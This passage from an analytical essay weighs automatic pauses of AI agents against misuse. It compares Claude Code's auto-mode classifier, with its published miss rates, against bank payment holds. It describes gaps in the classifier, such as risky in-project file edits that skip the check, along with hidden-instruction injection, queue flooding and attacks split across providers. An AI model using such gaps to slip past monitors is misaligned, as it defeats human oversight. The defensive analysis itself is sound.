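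A classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had refused six. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have increased the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point compared with the classifier alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of their own was at risk. People may be more careful with their own files. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, which shows that they are more careful with some questions than others. An agent that asked about the whole plan and then interrupted only for unusual actions might get more thoughtful answers.

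A more basic limit of approval requests is that attackers will approve their own agents' actions. The requests can protect users from an agent's mistakes or from instructions hidden in a web page the agent reads, but they don't protect other people from a user who misuses the agent.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Since 14 August 2026, a classifier has made most of these decisions by default for Claude Code users on individual and team plans. Anthropic calls this *auto mode*. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

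The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% comes from 52 real examples, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later designed attacks against the classifier and helped Anthropic improve it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

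*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the early version, found much worse results. It used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on what the agent could do were not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 such scenarios. Many of the risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. But an attacker can also choose difficult cases and look for routes that the classifier doesn't cover.

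Evidence from real sessions is more favourable. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Even a small false alarm rate adds up over a long session. If the classifier checks 50 harmless actions per session and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, 18% of sessions will have at least one wrongful block. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include a block of some kind. If 10% of the 10 million sessions in the staffing example went to human review, reviewers would need 100,000 hours a day instead of 1,000.

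Claude Code avoids this by having the agent handle most blocks itself. The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if no user is present. A provider could use a similar limit to decide when to pause a session and call a reviewer.

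The classifier would need a different test for misuse, however, because its decisions depend partly on whether the user has authorised an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. A malicious user really would have authorised the action, and the victim would still be harmed. Auto mode has some rules that users can't override by asking, such as a ban on sending secrets to outside services. But users can still switch to another mode or run the command themselves, so a check against misuse has to run where they can't turn it off.

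### How banks hold suspicious payments

Banks already stop suspicious payments and investigate afterwards, and the law in some countries limits how long they may take.

| Rule | Reason for the hold | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, since October 2024 | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer | End of the fourth business day |
| Singapore, since October 2025 | More than half the balance of a large account leaving within 24 hours | 24 hours, though the bank may reject the payment |
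| American brokers, proposed in August 2026 | Reasonable belief that there is fraud | 10 business days |
| American brokers, for vulnerable customers | Suspected financial exploitation | 55 business days, with a proposal for 145 |

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) give British banks until the end of the business day after they receive a payment order to establish their suspicion. By the same deadline, they must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what they need from the customer, unless doing so would be illegal. They also owe the customer any charges and interest that the delay causes, whether or not the payment goes through.

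American practice allows much longer holds. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, wants a short "speed bump" delay for customers of any age. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* proposed a limit of 145 business days, or nearly seven months, on holds for vulnerable adults. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* reports that a trade group supported short delays but warned that longer ones could effectively become freezes.

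The pause formula shows why a bank can usually hold a payment much longer than an AI provider can pause an agent. At 5% interest, delaying a £10,000 payment for four days costs about £5.50. If that is the only cost and a fraudster would otherwise get the whole sum, the hold is justified once the risk of fraud reaches about 0.06%. Pausing the agent in the earlier example for four days is justified only once the risk reaches 22%. Delaying some payments can also do serious harm, because a buyer whose deposit arrives four days late may lose a house.

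Singapore uses a fixed trigger instead of an estimate of risk. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025), the rule covers accounts with at least S$50,000. A thief who knows the rule could take S$98,000 from a S$200,000 account on the first day and almost S$50,000 on the second without triggering a hold. But the rule still limits how fast the thief can empty the account, which gives the owner a day to notice. A provider could similarly limit how many files an agent may delete or send out in a day.

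Customers have complained about the Singapore rule. Fintech News Singapore reports that one objected to a hold on transfers to their own account at another bank. The rule has exceptions to limit such problems. RegTech Analyst's *Singapore banks tighten anti-scam transfer rules* says the rule exempts standing instructions and bills from recognised organisations, and that customers can confirm urgent payments at a branch, at a cash machine or by telephone.

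When the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, consulted on its guidance, firms disagreed about how much discretion to allow. Many opposed a list of risk factors because it might lead banks to delay every payment that matched any of them. Others supported the list because they worried about delays to legitimate payments.

There is only indirect evidence of how well holds work. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that British losses to scams in which people are tricked into sending money fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. It evaluated a rule requiring banks to reimburse most victims, which took effect in the same month as the power to hold payments. Banks also improved their detection software, warned more customers and hired specialists, so it is unknown how much holds contributed. Still, acting before the money leaves is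 important, because banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to reimburse.

The stronger controls slowed some payments, mostly riskier ones, but Frontier Economics found limited evidence of wider harm to customers. Use of fast bank transfers kept growing.

The reimbursement rule may be the most useful part of the comparison. Banks that had received the most fraud faced the largest new bills, and the five with the highest fraud rates cut those rates by 52% to 94%. An AI provider usually doesn't compensate victims of attacks or innocent users whose work it interrupts. If it had to compensate both, it would have a financial reason to pause agents when the formula favours pausing and to hire enough reviewers to keep the pauses short.

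### Pauses that interrupt critical work

The most serious objection to automatic pauses is that some work is dangerous to interrupt. If software stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new database, staff may be unable to use either database until a reviewer opens the case. If the pause costs $500 a minute instead of $5, a 30-minute pause is justified only when the risk of misuse is at least 14%, up from 0.16%.

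The provider may not know that the agent is working for a hospital, so customers could register critical jobs in advance and name a contact who can answer questions at any hour. A five-minute call to the hospital's IT department could settle what a reviewer can't tell from the logs. But anyone who steals the hospital's key also gets its special treatment, so the provider should be able to reach the contact through details that can't be changed from within the account.

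Software can also stop an agent more carefully. It could let the agent finish or undo the current step before pausing, if that step is harmless by itself. Or it could block uploads and deletions while the agent continues to read and calculate. These options give an attacker a little more time, which matters less if the agent can't send anything out.

Users also need to know that the provider has paused their agent. Otherwise the pause looks like a technical fault, and the user may waste an hour trying to fix it. The British rule on notifying bank customers is a reasonable model, but a bank customer is usually the victim, while an AI provider may be notifying the attacker. The provider could say that it has paused the session and ask what the job is for, without revealing what caused the suspicion.

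### Attackers who flood the queue

Attackers can defeat the pause formula by making the queue so long that a provider following it stops pausing agents. In the staffing example, 50 reviewers finish 500 cases an hour, so an attacker who opened about 3,400 suspicious-looking sessions at once would raise the wait to nearly seven hours. Software would then let through new cases with a 2% risk, including the attacker's real one.

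One answer is for software to keep new accounts paused while reviewers help established customers first. A wrongful pause costs little when an account is an hour old and has no established work on it. At 10 cents a minute, even a three-day pause costs about $420 on average. The flood then mostly delays the attacker's own accounts. Genuine new customers would also face delays, and an attacker with enough stolen accounts could still fill the main queue.

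Someone could also trigger pauses deliberately to disrupt other people's work. Text hidden on a web page might get their agents to attempt something forbidden, so that software stops them. A business could disrupt a competitor this way without using the competitor's account. Claude Code screens web pages and files for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only about 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. However, the test counted harmful actions that went through, and an attacker who only wants to cause a pause just needs the agent to attempt a forbidden action.

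### Agents spread over several providers

An attacker can use one company's model to look for weaknesses, another's to write the code that exploits them, and a downloaded model for anything the first two refuse. Each company then sees only part of the attack. This is similar to the earlier example, where 12 suspicious steps were spread over four accounts and the probability of an attack stayed below 0.3% for each account.

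Fast review helps because a 30-minute wait justifies pausing an agent even when the probability of misuse is only 0.16%. But many honest users also take three suspicious steps, and pausing them all could produce far more cases than the reviewers can handle. The formula doesn't include the cost of hiring more reviewers.

Like a ban, a pause may just send the attacker to another company. British payment scammers may have made a similar shift to international payments, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover. Domestic losses fell by £73 million a year, while losses on international payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics could not tell how much of the rise came from fraudsters changing their methods.

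Companies could warn one another when they pause an agent, giving details such as the internet address it was attacking. The warning would have to arrive within minutes to be useful against a three-hour attack. British banks have struggled to share data this quickly. They told Frontier Economics that sharing becomes valuable only once most firms take part, that small firms may pay more than they gain, and that attempts to make it compulsory had stalled. For AI companies, most paused users are also innocent, so a warning could lead several companies to cut off the same person by mistake. Companies that receive a warning should therefore look more closely rather than automatically copy the pause.

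### Holding back the model

A provider can also delay releasing a model until it has better ways to detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

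The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks before Anthropic starts training its next model. That delay is meant mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it and requires no review queue, but it also keeps the model from every innocent user. It has no effect on models that Anthropic has already released or on other companies' models. The withholding ends when the classifiers improve, so its lasting value depends on how much better they get. In the staffing example, software pauses 10,000 sessions a day to stop 200 attacks. If a better classifier could stop the same 200 with 2,000 pauses, reviewers would need 200 hours a day instead of 1,000, and 1,800 innocent users would be waiting for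 them instead of 9,800.
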